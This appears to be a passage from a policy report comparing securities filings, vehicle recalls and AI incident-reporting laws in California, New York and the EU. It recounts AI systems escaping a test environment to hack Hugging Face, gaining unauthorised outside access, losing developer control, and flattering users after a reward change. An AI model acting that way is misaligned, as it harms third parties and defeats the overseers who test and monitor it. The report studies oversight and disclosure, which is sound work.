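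|---|---|---|
| What happened | Claude gained unauthorised access to outside systems in four incidents, and took less serious unintended actions of four types | Safeguards "have been" circumvented |
| Explanation | A misconfigured test connected Claude to the internet after it had been told that it was in a simulation | Misalignment, badly specified objectives or self-preserving behaviour could cause harm |
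| Extent of the search | About 141,000 transcripts at first, later about 481 million | No figure |

The posts also disclose a design decision. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says that the models ran without the cyber safeguards that the company builds into its released models, and calls this standard for such tests. That decision helps explain why those safeguards did not stop the intrusions. A reader who saw only the quoted warning might think that Claude had defeated active safeguards.

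In this case the voluntary posts were more specific than the warnings quoted from a compulsory filing. The filing is still useful as a check, because Anthropic is liable to investors for what it wrote there, and the posts also leave things out. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) omits the names of the affected organisations, and some details, to protect their systems. The offering may also have encouraged the posts, since Anthropic had submitted a confidential draft of the statement on June 1, and a company about to sell shares does not want bad news to surface afterwards. Anthropic gave transparency as its reason for publishing them.

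In its registration statement, Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. It also told investors that its refusal to allow its models to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons had led to a public dispute with the US government, and that customers might delay or cancel purchases as a result.

*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) identifies another business reason. Anthropic plans to use AI to speed up the development of better AI, and told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it didn't. Recall reports seldom contain a motive this plain. But Mowshowitz found most of the document repetitive, and thought it understated the danger and treated misalignment as an ordinary business problem.

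Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else, and argues that AI companies need a second prospectus for the public. The proposal addresses a real gap. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its shareholders' interests against those of other people its conduct materially affects. That duty governs how the company is run, but materiality still determines what it must tell investors.

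### What enforcement adds

The SEC does not check whether a company's account of its product is true before the company sells shares. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus". False statements usually come to light later, through an SEC case or a shareholder suit.

The SEC has brought several cases over false claims about AI. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay a total of $400,000 to settle charges that they had claimed to use AI in ways they did not.

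The SEC's case against Presto Automation, a listed company that sold a voice system for taking drive-through orders, revealed more about how a product worked. Presto had claimed that the system removed the need for people to take orders. In January 2025 the SEC found that the vast majority of orders had required human help, and that an earlier version had run on another company's technology. Presto settled without paying a penalty. When a person steps in is a design decision, and the SEC's order described an arrangement that drive-through customers could not see.

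These cases involve companies that exaggerate what their AI can do. A company that describes its AI accurately, or says nothing about it, is unlikely to face one, however risky the design. The SEC would have had no false claim to pursue if Presto had never mentioned automation.

In September 2024, a federal judge in California dismissed the complaint in *Lamontagne v. Tesla*, in which shareholders sued over Tesla's claims about Autopilot and FSD. Some of the statements were about Tesla's plans, and the law protects many predictions, especially when a company includes meaningful warnings. For other statements, the shareholders had not adequately alleged that they were false, or that Musk knew they were false when he made them.

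This protection also helps explain why risk factors are so long. A company that warns of almost everything is harder to sue when one of its predictions fails. The protection does not cover initial public offerings, so companies going public have to be more careful about what they promise.

Shareholder suits rarely bring out internal documents early, because the law generally stops the parties from demanding them until the judge has decided whether to dismiss the case. Shareholders therefore have to show that an executive probably knew the truth before they can see the company's emails. NHTSA, by contrast, can demand a document such as "Radar Saves Us" without first alleging fraud.

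### Securities filings against the four tests

Companies sometimes state a design choice outright in a securities filing, as SpaceX did with Grok, but more often they give a general warning, which rarely shows whether the behaviour was chosen, learned or a malfunction. The filings are more useful for finding commercial motives, which recall reports usually leave out.

The filings add less to what was already public about behaviour. The quoted passages on Grok and Claude contain no system instructions (a developer's standing directions to a model), no thresholds for refusing a request and no test results. For those, a reader would do better to start with what the developer publishes voluntarily. Anthropic, for example, publishes a system card describing the model's abilities and behaviour with each model release.

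The main strength of securities filings is that anyone can search them for free, without a records request. Senior executives are also personally responsible for them. Chief executives and finance chiefs must certify annual and quarterly reports, and one who wilfully certifies a false report can go to prison for up to 20 years. Finding the useful sentence still takes time. The 69,800 words on risk in Anthropic's statement would take more than four and a half hours to read at 250 words a minute.

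The SEC also publishes its staff's letters to companies and the companies' replies, at least 20 business days after finishing a review. Its database labels the staff's letters UPLOAD and the replies CORRESP. Like NHTSA's information requests, the letters can show which passages an official found unclear. The SEC declared Anthropic's registration statement effective on November 18, 2026, according to Anthropic (2026), so any letters about it could appear as early as mid-December.

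The timing of securities filings suits investors better than users. Anthropic published its registration statement 23 days before it priced its shares, which gave buyers some time to read it, but people had already been using Claude for years. A decision that a listed company makes in January may not appear in a quarterly report until May, if at all.

Most private companies file none of these reports, even if many people use their products. OpenAI submitted a confidential draft registration statement in June 2026 but had not decided when to sell shares, according to *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026). No public version was known as of early December. OpenAI must publish the statement at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors, but it can keep the draft confidential if it stays private.

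## What AI developers must now report, and who may read it

OpenAI can keep its draft registration statement confidential, but it must still comply with AI reporting laws, which apply whether or not a developer sells shares. California's law took effect in January 2026, New York's takes effect in January 2027, and the EU has been phasing in its AI Act since 2025. All three require developers to report serious incidents to an authority, but none expressly requires them to state in the report whether they intended the behaviour. The EU also requires developers to record their main design choices, though mostly in documents that only officials can read.

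### What California makes developers publish

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. It draws on *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a group of researchers wrote at Newsom's request. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A developer that achieved the same abilities with computing below that threshold would have no obligations under the act. By January 1, 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definition.

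Most of the duties fall on large developers, those whose revenue, together with their affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish a frontier AI framework describing how it manages catastrophic risk, including the thresholds it uses to decide that a model's abilities could be dangerous and how it reviews its safeguards before releasing a model.

"Catastrophic risk" has a narrow meaning here. It is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of these things:

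- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

With each new frontier model, the developer must also publish a transparency report listing its release date, supported languages, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must include summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results. A system card can serve as the report if it contains all this.

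The documents are compulsory, but the developer decides most of what goes into them. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". A developer can write under "intended uses" that a model is meant for programming and leave out design decisions such as when it will run a command without asking permission.

The rule on changes is more useful. A large developer that materially modifies its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. If it raises the threshold for holding back a model, the public should learn of the change and the stated reason, whereas recall reports do not have to explain a choice. But the rule covers only the management of catastrophic risk, and the justification could be one vague sentence.

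Developers may redact these published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted versions for five years. Readers of a redacted framework should therefore learn more about what was withheld than readers of Tesla's one-sentence public response about the Cybercab.

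### Critical safety incidents in California

A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The act recognises four kinds of incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produced), changes them or steals them, and this causes death or injury.
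2. A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Deception is the only kind of incident that developers must report before anyone has suffered harm. Deception and loss of control imply behaviour that the developer didn't want, so a model that did what its developer intended would seldom cause a reportable incident unless it caused a catastrophe.

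Suppose a company sells an AI agent, a model that can carry out tasks on a customer's computer. The agent deletes files without asking whenever it estimates the chance of a mistake at below 2%, a figure the company chose because customers disliked constant requests for permission. The agent then wrongly deletes files belonging to 40,000 customers, who lose an average of $500 each, or $20 million in total. The company would not have to report anything to California, because the loss is a fiftieth of the billion-dollar threshold, nobody was hurt, and the agent followed the rule it had been given without deceiving its developer or escaping its control.

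When a developer does have to report, the state's form must include four items:

- the date of the incident
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident
- "a short and plain statement" describing it
- whether it was associated with internal use of the model

Developers submit these reports through a portal described on the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) web page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The public can report incidents there too. Large developers use it to send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

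Incident reports, internal-use summaries and reports from whistleblowers protected by SB 53 are all exempt from California's Public Records Act. The office or the Attorney General may pass incident and whistleblower reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. From January 1, 2027, the office must produce a yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed, containing only "anonymized and aggregated information". The exemption does not stop a developer from publishing its own incident report.

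A large developer that fails to report an incident can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. The same penalty applies to materially false statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the penalty clause doesn't cover them.

### New York's RAISE Act

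Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act in December 2025, on condition that legislators amend it. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that she signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and that it aligns some important definitions with California's. The amending bill, S 8828, added registration and reporting duties, according to MLex's *New York expands requirements of state's AI transparency law* (2026).

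New York's deadline is much shorter. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one occurred, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*. Like the five-day deadline for recalls, this one starts when the company reaches a conclusion, so a slow internal inquiry can delay the report.

The reports go to the state's Department of Financial Services, where a new office will register developers, charge them fees and publish information annually. The office can also write regulations, which may be the most important difference from California for anyone interested in design decisions. Without a new statute, it could perhaps add a question about whether the developer intended the behaviour.

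MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final act also omits the third-party audits and whistleblower protections in earlier drafts, and lowers the fines. The maximum is now $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Outsiders' access to the reports will depend partly on how the new office works. New York agencies can already refuse records requests to protect trade secrets or someone's safety.

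### Whether federal law overrides the states

SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, meaning that federal law takes priority over a state's. No federal statute overriding either state's AI law was known by early December 2026, though there have been several attempts:

- In November 2025, a coalition of 36 attorneys general opposed a pre-emption clause proposed for the annual defence bill, according to California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025).
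- In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI regulation. Hochul signed the RAISE Act days later, as the National Law Review pointed out. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute by itself.
- The Federal Communications Commission asked whether it could use its own powers to pre-empt state AI laws. California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025) records the objections of a group of states.

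Congress was still deadlocked in August 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026). By October, companies were starting to adopt Trump's self-regulatory safety framework, Duball reported in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*.

Federal rules could also replace the state reports without overriding the state laws. California's Office of Emergency Services can let developers follow an equivalent or stricter federal standard for reporting incidents instead, even if that standard doesn't require a report to California. According to the law firm Davis Polk, New York's new office has a similar power. If a federal agency set such a standard, the state summaries might leave out many incidents.

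### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, has separate reporting duties for particular uses of AI and for the most capable general-purpose models.

Article 73 covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. The provider must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it happened. "Serious incident" means an incident or malfunction that leads, even indirectly, to one of these outcomes:

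- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

This definition is much broader than California's. A single death is enough, and so is unlawful discrimination by a recruitment system. Because the Act refers to "an incident or malfunctioning", the definition can include behaviour that the provider chose. If a company designed a recruitment system to mark down applicants with employment gaps, and this unlawfully disadvantaged women, the company could not avoid reporting by arguing that the software worked as designed.

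The provider must report an incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, or within 10 days if someone died and 2 days if critical infrastructure was disrupted. It must also investigate and take corrective action. During the investigation, it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. American vehicle law has no such rule for recalls, and Waymo had updated all its cars before it filed the school-bus recall.

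The EU has moved to postpone its rules for high-risk AI from August 2, 2026 to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 73 will have little effect until then, because it covers only systems that those rules classify as high-risk.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Since August 2, 2025, providers of these models have had to track serious incidents and report them, along with possible corrective measures, to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay".

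The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which independent experts drafted for the Commission, fills in the details. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the code to show that they comply with Article 55. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined. Signatories promise a first incident report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

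Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a provider to restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million. The Commission can impose the same fine for misleading answers to a formal request for information. By comparison, a carmaker that knowingly misleads NHTSA in a certified answer faces a maximum penalty of about $1.4 million.

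Article 78 requires the authorities to keep trade secrets and other sensitive business information confidential. People can still request a record from the Commission under the EU's general rules on access to documents, and the public interest in disclosure can override commercial interests. This gives outsiders slightly more scope to obtain records than California's blanket exemption does.

### The duties compared

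The last row shows a vehicle recall report for comparison.

| Duty | Trigger | Deadline | Required content | Who may read it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | Date, why it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use | State officials, with an anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | $1 million per violation |
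| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | A critical safety incident | 72 hours | A short report like California's, plus anything the new office requires | The Department of Financial Services, which will also publish information annually | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | A serious incident | 2, 10 or 15 days | No list of fields in the Act, but the provider must investigate the incident | National authorities, which notify the Commission | Set by each member state |
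| EU, Article 55 (most capable models) | A serious incident | "Without undue delay", or 2 to 15 days under the Code | Relevant information and possible corrective measures, with a root-cause analysis under the Code | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| US vehicle recall report | A safety-related defect | Five working days | The defect, the risk, the chronology and the remedy | Anyone | About $139 million for a related series of violations |

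### Whether developers must state what they intended

Suppose the file-deleting agent had done enough damage for the incident to be reportable in California. The company could complete the description with a sentence such as "An agent deleted customers' files during normal use". That description would get the lowest grade, "outcome only", in a recall report. The company would not have to mention the 2% rule, who had approved it, or what the company had changed afterwards.

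California's second item, the reasons an incident qualifies, hints at what the developer intended. A developer that reports a loss of control implies that it did not intend what the model did. But the state learns nothing from this about the decisions that made the loss of control possible, such as removing a safeguard during a test.

California's form also has no field for a remedy, which in the recall reports was often the best evidence of a design choice. SB 53 lets developers amend an incident report when they learn more but doesn't require them to, so even an official with access to the file may have no later version to compare with the first.

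A report under the EU's Code of Practice would probably reveal more. A signatory has to report the chain of events, its response, and a root-cause analysis that covers the output that led to the incident and the contributing factors, including any safeguards that failed. A conscientious engineer could hardly explain the deleted files without mentioning the 2% rule. But the Code has no field for whether the developer intended the behaviour, and a less forthcoming company might write only that the agent had "misjudged the risk".

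Two other European documents come closer to a direct question about design.

The first is the model report that the Code requires signatories to send the AI Office, normally by the time they release a model in the EU. It must explain how the developer intends the model to behave, including the principles it should follow, how it should rank principles and instructions, the topics on which it should refuse, and its system instructions. In a recall report, such a ranking would count as a stated priority. The AI Office could compare the report with what the model does and judge whether a particular behaviour was intended.

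The model report gives even officials limited information. A developer can meet this requirement by linking to a document it has already published, and then the report adds nothing on the subject. The report also describes intended behaviour in general terms, so a number like the agent's 2% might appear only in the product's code. The public gets less, because signatories publish a summary only where this is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information from it.

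The second is the technical documentation that Article 53 requires from most providers of general-purpose models. Under the Act's Annex XI, it must set out "the key design choices including the rationale and assumptions made" and what the model is designed to optimise for. Providers of high-risk systems will have to keep similar documentation, including any trade-offs they made in choosing technical solutions.

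These requirements resemble the American emissions rule that Volkswagen broke, except that an AI provider does not have to submit its documentation before selling the product. The provider must record the reasons for its design, but it hands over the record only if the AI Office or a national authority asks, so people outside the company might never see it.

### Defects and events

A recall begins with a defect in a product, whether or not it has hurt anyone. Recalls are hard to keep private because owners must learn that their cars need fixing.

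Most of the AI reporting duties begin with a harmful event or the risk of a catastrophe. The developer has to describe what happened on a particular day, but not how the product normally behaves. The law has mostly achieved its purpose once an official has the report, and nobody has to tell the agent's other customers that it still deletes files below 2%.

The difference affects what an outsider can learn from each type of record:

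| | Defect-based duty | Event-based duty |
|---|---|---|
| When it applies | When a product poses an unreasonable risk, even if it has hurt nobody | Usually after serious harm |
| Subject of the report | How the product behaves, and when | What happened on one occasion |
| What the company says about the fix | How it will remedy the defect | In California, nothing |
| Who learns of it | Owners and the public | An authority |

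Legislators had good reason not to copy vehicle law. A car has a fairly definite function, so engineers and regulators can usually agree that driving into a closed lane is wrong. A general-purpose model does not, so if a chatbot refuses a medical question, one user may call the refusal a defect and another a sensible precaution. A duty to report every "defect" in a chatbot could produce thousands of reports that nobody reads.

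SB 53 also has a different purpose, which is to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy, according to *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026). Developers design their own safety practices and disclose evidence about them, and government bodies check their claims. On that view, officials are the main readers of incident reports, which would reveal the design of ordinary products only incidentally, if at all.

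Developers also don't need to send letters to users of a model that runs on the developer's own computers, because they can change it for everyone at once. This doesn't rule out public reporting, since Waymo can also update its whole fleet remotely and still has to file public recall reports.

One EU duty works more like a recall. Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the Act must correct, disable, withdraw or recall it, and inform the businesses that distribute or use it. If the system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must also investigate the causes and tell the authorities about the violation and the remedy, even if no one has been injured. But the Act does not require the provider to publish what it tells the authorities, and the duty depends on the high-risk rules that the EU has moved to postpone.

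In August 2026 OpenAI proposed changes to California's SB 53 that would move it partway towards a risk-based trigger. The law would cover models still in training or evaluation, and developers would have to monitor them for conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise confidential information. The word "could" would bring in some events before anyone was injured, but developers would still be describing an event and not the standing rule behind it.

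In November, Newsom's administration went further and recommended wider incident reporting, state safety standards and independent testing throughout a model's development (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). These recommendations are not law. *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026) describes a law Newsom had already signed in September, under which the state will certify independent organisations to review AI models for safety risks. These reviewers might see design decisions that never appear in an incident report.

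### What developers have filed so far

Outsiders can read the frameworks and transparency reports that developers publish under SB 53, but not the incident reports. The public cannot yet tell how many incidents, if any, developers have reported, because the portal page gives no count and the first yearly summary is not due until 2027. New York's reporting duty has not started, and no official summary of incident reports under the EU AI Act was known by early December 2026.

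The best-known AI incident of 2026 occurred in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI disclosed the incident voluntarily. State officials said it did not meet the threshold for compulsory reporting under SB 53, California's AI safety law, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

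More came out through a lawsuit. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September, later served OpenAI with a subpoena, and then sued the company in November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Its caption cites California's unfair-competition and nuisance laws rather than SB 53.

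A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, so OpenAI may not have had to report any of the 80 cases. But the figure does suggest that a lot can happen below that threshold. If the state's first summary lists few incidents or none, that will be only weak evidence that little went wrong.

The state also alleges that a design decision contributed to the attack. It says OpenAI builds safeguards into its released models but deliberately omits or removes them during training and experiments. No court has tested this claim. A recall report might include this kind of information, but California does not ask for it on its incident form.

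### The argument over confidential reports

California's legislators wrote that they exempted incident reports from records requests because publishing them could "threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident". This argument is strong in the first days after an incident. Publishing a report then would help another attacker if it described how a model got past a monitoring system that other developers also use, or a weakness in a hospital's network that nobody had repaired yet.

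Supporters of confidentiality also argue that it makes companies more candid. The law requires developers to report certain incidents, but they must judge which ones qualify, and phrases such as "materially increased catastrophic risk" leave room for doubt. A company that expects headlines and lawsuits may decide that a borderline case does not count. If only officials will read the report, the company may file one to be safe, and its engineers may write more than the minimum.

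Aviation offers some support for this. NASA has collected confidential safety reports from pilots and other aviation workers since 1976, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally does not punish people for unintentional violations that they report. However, NASA removes identifying details and puts the reports in a public database, so only the reporter's identity stays confidential. This would be harder to do for AI because there are only a handful of frontier developers, compared with hundreds of thousands of pilots, and a single detail about a model might reveal who made it.

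Trade secrets are a further concern. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports that xAI sued over a different California law, which makes developers disclose what data they trained on. The company called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". A short description of an incident would usually reveal much less of value to a competitor than a disclosure of training data would.

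One argument against confidentiality is that it keeps information from the people who bear the risk. If an agent deletes files under a rule that is still in force, the agent's other customers would want to know, but they can't read a confidential report filed with the state. Other developers also lose a chance to look for the same fault in their own models. SB 53's own findings state that public trust "would significantly benefit from access to information" about what frontier AI can do.

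Secrecy also makes it harder to check officials' work. The Office of Emergency Services must review every report developers submit, but the act does not require it to publish an assessment of each one. If the office misunderstood a report or did nothing about it, nobody outside government could point this out. When NHTSA makes a mistake, people can read the recall reports and dispute its conclusions.

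The argument that confidentiality encourages candour also looks weaker next to the vehicle records. Carmakers know that the public, their competitors and opposing lawyers will read every recall report, and they still file almost a thousand a year. Even an evasive public report can be useful, because people outside government can check it against other evidence, which they can't do with a confidential one. Carmakers do have the advantage, though, of often having a fix ready, or nearly ready, by the time the report appears.

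AI incident reports could stay confidential until the developer has dealt with the danger, and then become public with any remaining sensitive details removed. Security researchers already do something similar with software flaws. They usually tell the company first and give it time to write a fix, often about 90 days, before they publish. SB 53 already requires developers that redact their frameworks and transparency reports to explain what kind of material they removed and why. The same rules could probably apply to a four-item incident report published a few months after the event.

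Publishing every California incident report would reveal little about design decisions unless the form also changed. Readers would get a date, a legal category, a short description and a note on internal use. For them to learn about something like the agent's 2% rule, developers would have to state under what conditions the reported behavior occurs, whether anyone chose those conditions, and what has changed since.

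## Whether the AI duties would have revealed known chatbot and agent decisions

The file-deleting agent is hypothetical, but the public already knows of several real decisions about chatbots and agents. Most date from 2025, before California's SB 53 took effect. If SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU AI Act had all been fully in force at the time, would each company have had to report anything, and could anyone outside government have read the report?

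### OpenAI's flattering update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on April 28 and on May 2 published an explanation of what had gone wrong, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their replies and making high-scoring replies more likely. The score combines several "reward signals", such as whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

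This can produce flattery. In a hypothetical case, a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan, and the model could give either of two replies.

| Reply | Main signal | Users' ratings | Total if ratings count for 10% | Total if ratings count for 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Flattering | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.66 |

Training favours the candid reply when the weight is 10% and the flattering one when it is 40%. The weight is a design decision because someone has to choose it, whereas the resulting flattery is learned behaviour that nobody asked for. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, including the new signal, had together weakened the main signal that kept flattery in check.

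OpenAI also decided to release the update even though some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The standard tests looked good, the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, and OpenAI had no pre-release test for flattery. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* contrasts this with the company's promise of "rigorous measurement" and treats the release as premature. OpenAI itself described the launch as "the wrong call". The company had decided how thoroughly to test the model and how much weight to give testers' impressions when other results were good, but the testers' objection was too vague to show that OpenAI knew the model flattered users.

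None of the three laws would clearly have required an incident report. The update caused no catastrophe or loss of control as California defines them. The European duty would have applied only if the flattery had led to serious harm, such as harm to someone's health. OpenAI mentioned that kind of risk but didn't report a case. The reward signals would belong in the technical documentation that EU officials can request.

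The voluntary account therefore gave the public more information than the law would have, but it came late. OpenAI admitted that it hadn't announced the update beforehand and that its release notes had contained too little about the changes.

### Meta's rules for chatbots talking to children

In August 2025 Reuters reported on a leaked Meta document of more than 200 pages, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which set out what the company's chatbots could say. One rule allowed them to engage a child in "romantic or sensual" conversations. According to the Reuters article, which Global News carried, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the rules. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. It removed the passages that allowed flirtation and romantic roleplay with children after Reuters asked about them.

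Senator Markey, who had also questioned Tesla about rolling stops, noted in a letter to Meta that the company now called the rule's inclusion an error. Somebody wrote the rule and several departments approved the document, so the error was not a malfunction. The approvers may have overlooked one example among 200 pages, or they may have read it and Meta later regretted it.

The rule is good evidence of what Meta was willing to permit, but weaker evidence of what it wanted. eWeek's *Meta AI Allowed ‘Romantic or Sensual’ Chats With Children* explains that the document defined acceptable outputs, which were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable". Meta set a limit on what staff should tolerate when they trained the chatbots, and how often the chatbots approached that limit would depend on what they had learned.

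Meta would not have had to file an incident report, because a written rule is not an incident. The closest European requirement is the model report under the Code of Practice, which Meta declined to sign. A company that did sign could describe its policy on children in a general sentence and omit the examples, which were what alarmed people in Meta's case.

The software developer Simon Willison (2025) found the rules grim but thought such documents were among the best available descriptions of how chatbots can be expected to behave. He understood why Meta had kept this one confidential and wished developers would disclose more of these decisions. None of the three laws requires a company to publish its internal rulebook.

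### xAI's instructions to Grok

Grok's system instructions caused public trouble for xAI three times in 2025, and outsiders learned of them in a different way each time.

In February, users found an instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. They could find it because xAI left the instructions visible. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI's chief engineer, Igor Babuschkin, blamed a former OpenAI employee who hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". He said that the company had reversed the change as soon as people pointed it out, and that Musk had not been involved.

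In May, Grok began posting about "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said that on May 14 someone had made an unauthorised change directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. According to IT-Online, the company promised to publish Grok's instructions on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so the public could review every change. heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* pointed out that xAI had not explained how an unauthorised person got such extensive access, or why nobody noticed at first.

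The July episode is harder to classify. Over the Fourth of July weekend, xAI added a published instruction not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims, and Grok later posted antisemitic comments (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). The new instructions also required Grok to substantiate such claims and to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased (Fortune, 2025). Readers could easily have concluded that the published wording caused the posts.

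xAI gave another explanation. On July 7, it said, a software update had accidentally brought back a set of old instructions, which stayed in use for 16 hours (Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*). If so, somebody had once chosen those instructions and xAI had withdrawn them, so a malfunction revived an abandoned design decision. Anyone who relied on the published instructions would probably have missed it, because the text on display was not all that Grok was following. xAI's account does not rule out that the newly published instruction contributed as well.

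None of these episodes would have met California's definition of a critical safety incident, and probably none met Europe's. System instructions belong in the model report that xAI must send the AI Office, but developers normally write that report for a model's release, so it might never mention an instruction that lasted 16 hours. Publishing the instructions voluntarily worked better, at least in February, when users found the problem themselves.

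### Design choices alleged in lawsuits over deaths

Bereaved families and state officials have made claims in court about how developers designed their chatbots. Bloomberg Law's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025) mentions a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT guided a teenager to suicide. In June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* alleges that the company knowingly released ChatGPT while concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings.

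These are allegations in a complaint written by the company's opponent, whereas a recall report contains the company's own account, given under a legal duty. If Florida proves that managers received specific warnings and released the product anyway, they would have decided to accept a known behaviour, like the manager who approved the delivery robots. If it proves only that the chatbot gave terrible replies, the replies could be learned behaviour that nobody had foreseen.

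Bloomberg Law also reports that California's Attorney General was encouraged by steps OpenAI took after the suit over the teenager. These steps are weak evidence about the earlier design, since a company may change a product because it was unsafe or because it is being sued.

The EU's duties would be the most likely to apply here, since a single death is enough to trigger them. OpenAI signed the Code, so it would have owed the AI Office a root-cause analysis if it accepted that its model had played a part. California would probably have received nothing, because one death counts there only if it results from something like a stolen model or a loss of control, and a harmful chatbot reply isn't clearly a loss of control. The family would not have had automatic access to a report in either place, but a lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal documents if the case gets that far.

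### How OpenAI set up the test that led to the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. Many of them found a way to communicate, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, and OpenAI acknowledged on July 21 that its agents were responsible.

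Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack another company, so the attack was learned behaviour. The conditions that made it possible included several choices, which OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes:

| What OpenAI did | The reason it gave |
|---|---|
| Ran the models with weaker safeguards than its released products have | To learn what the models could do, and what safeguards they would need |
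| Connected the isolated environment to an internal service that could itself reach the internet | To let the models install software |
| Did not run its monitors of the models' written reasoning on these tests | None |
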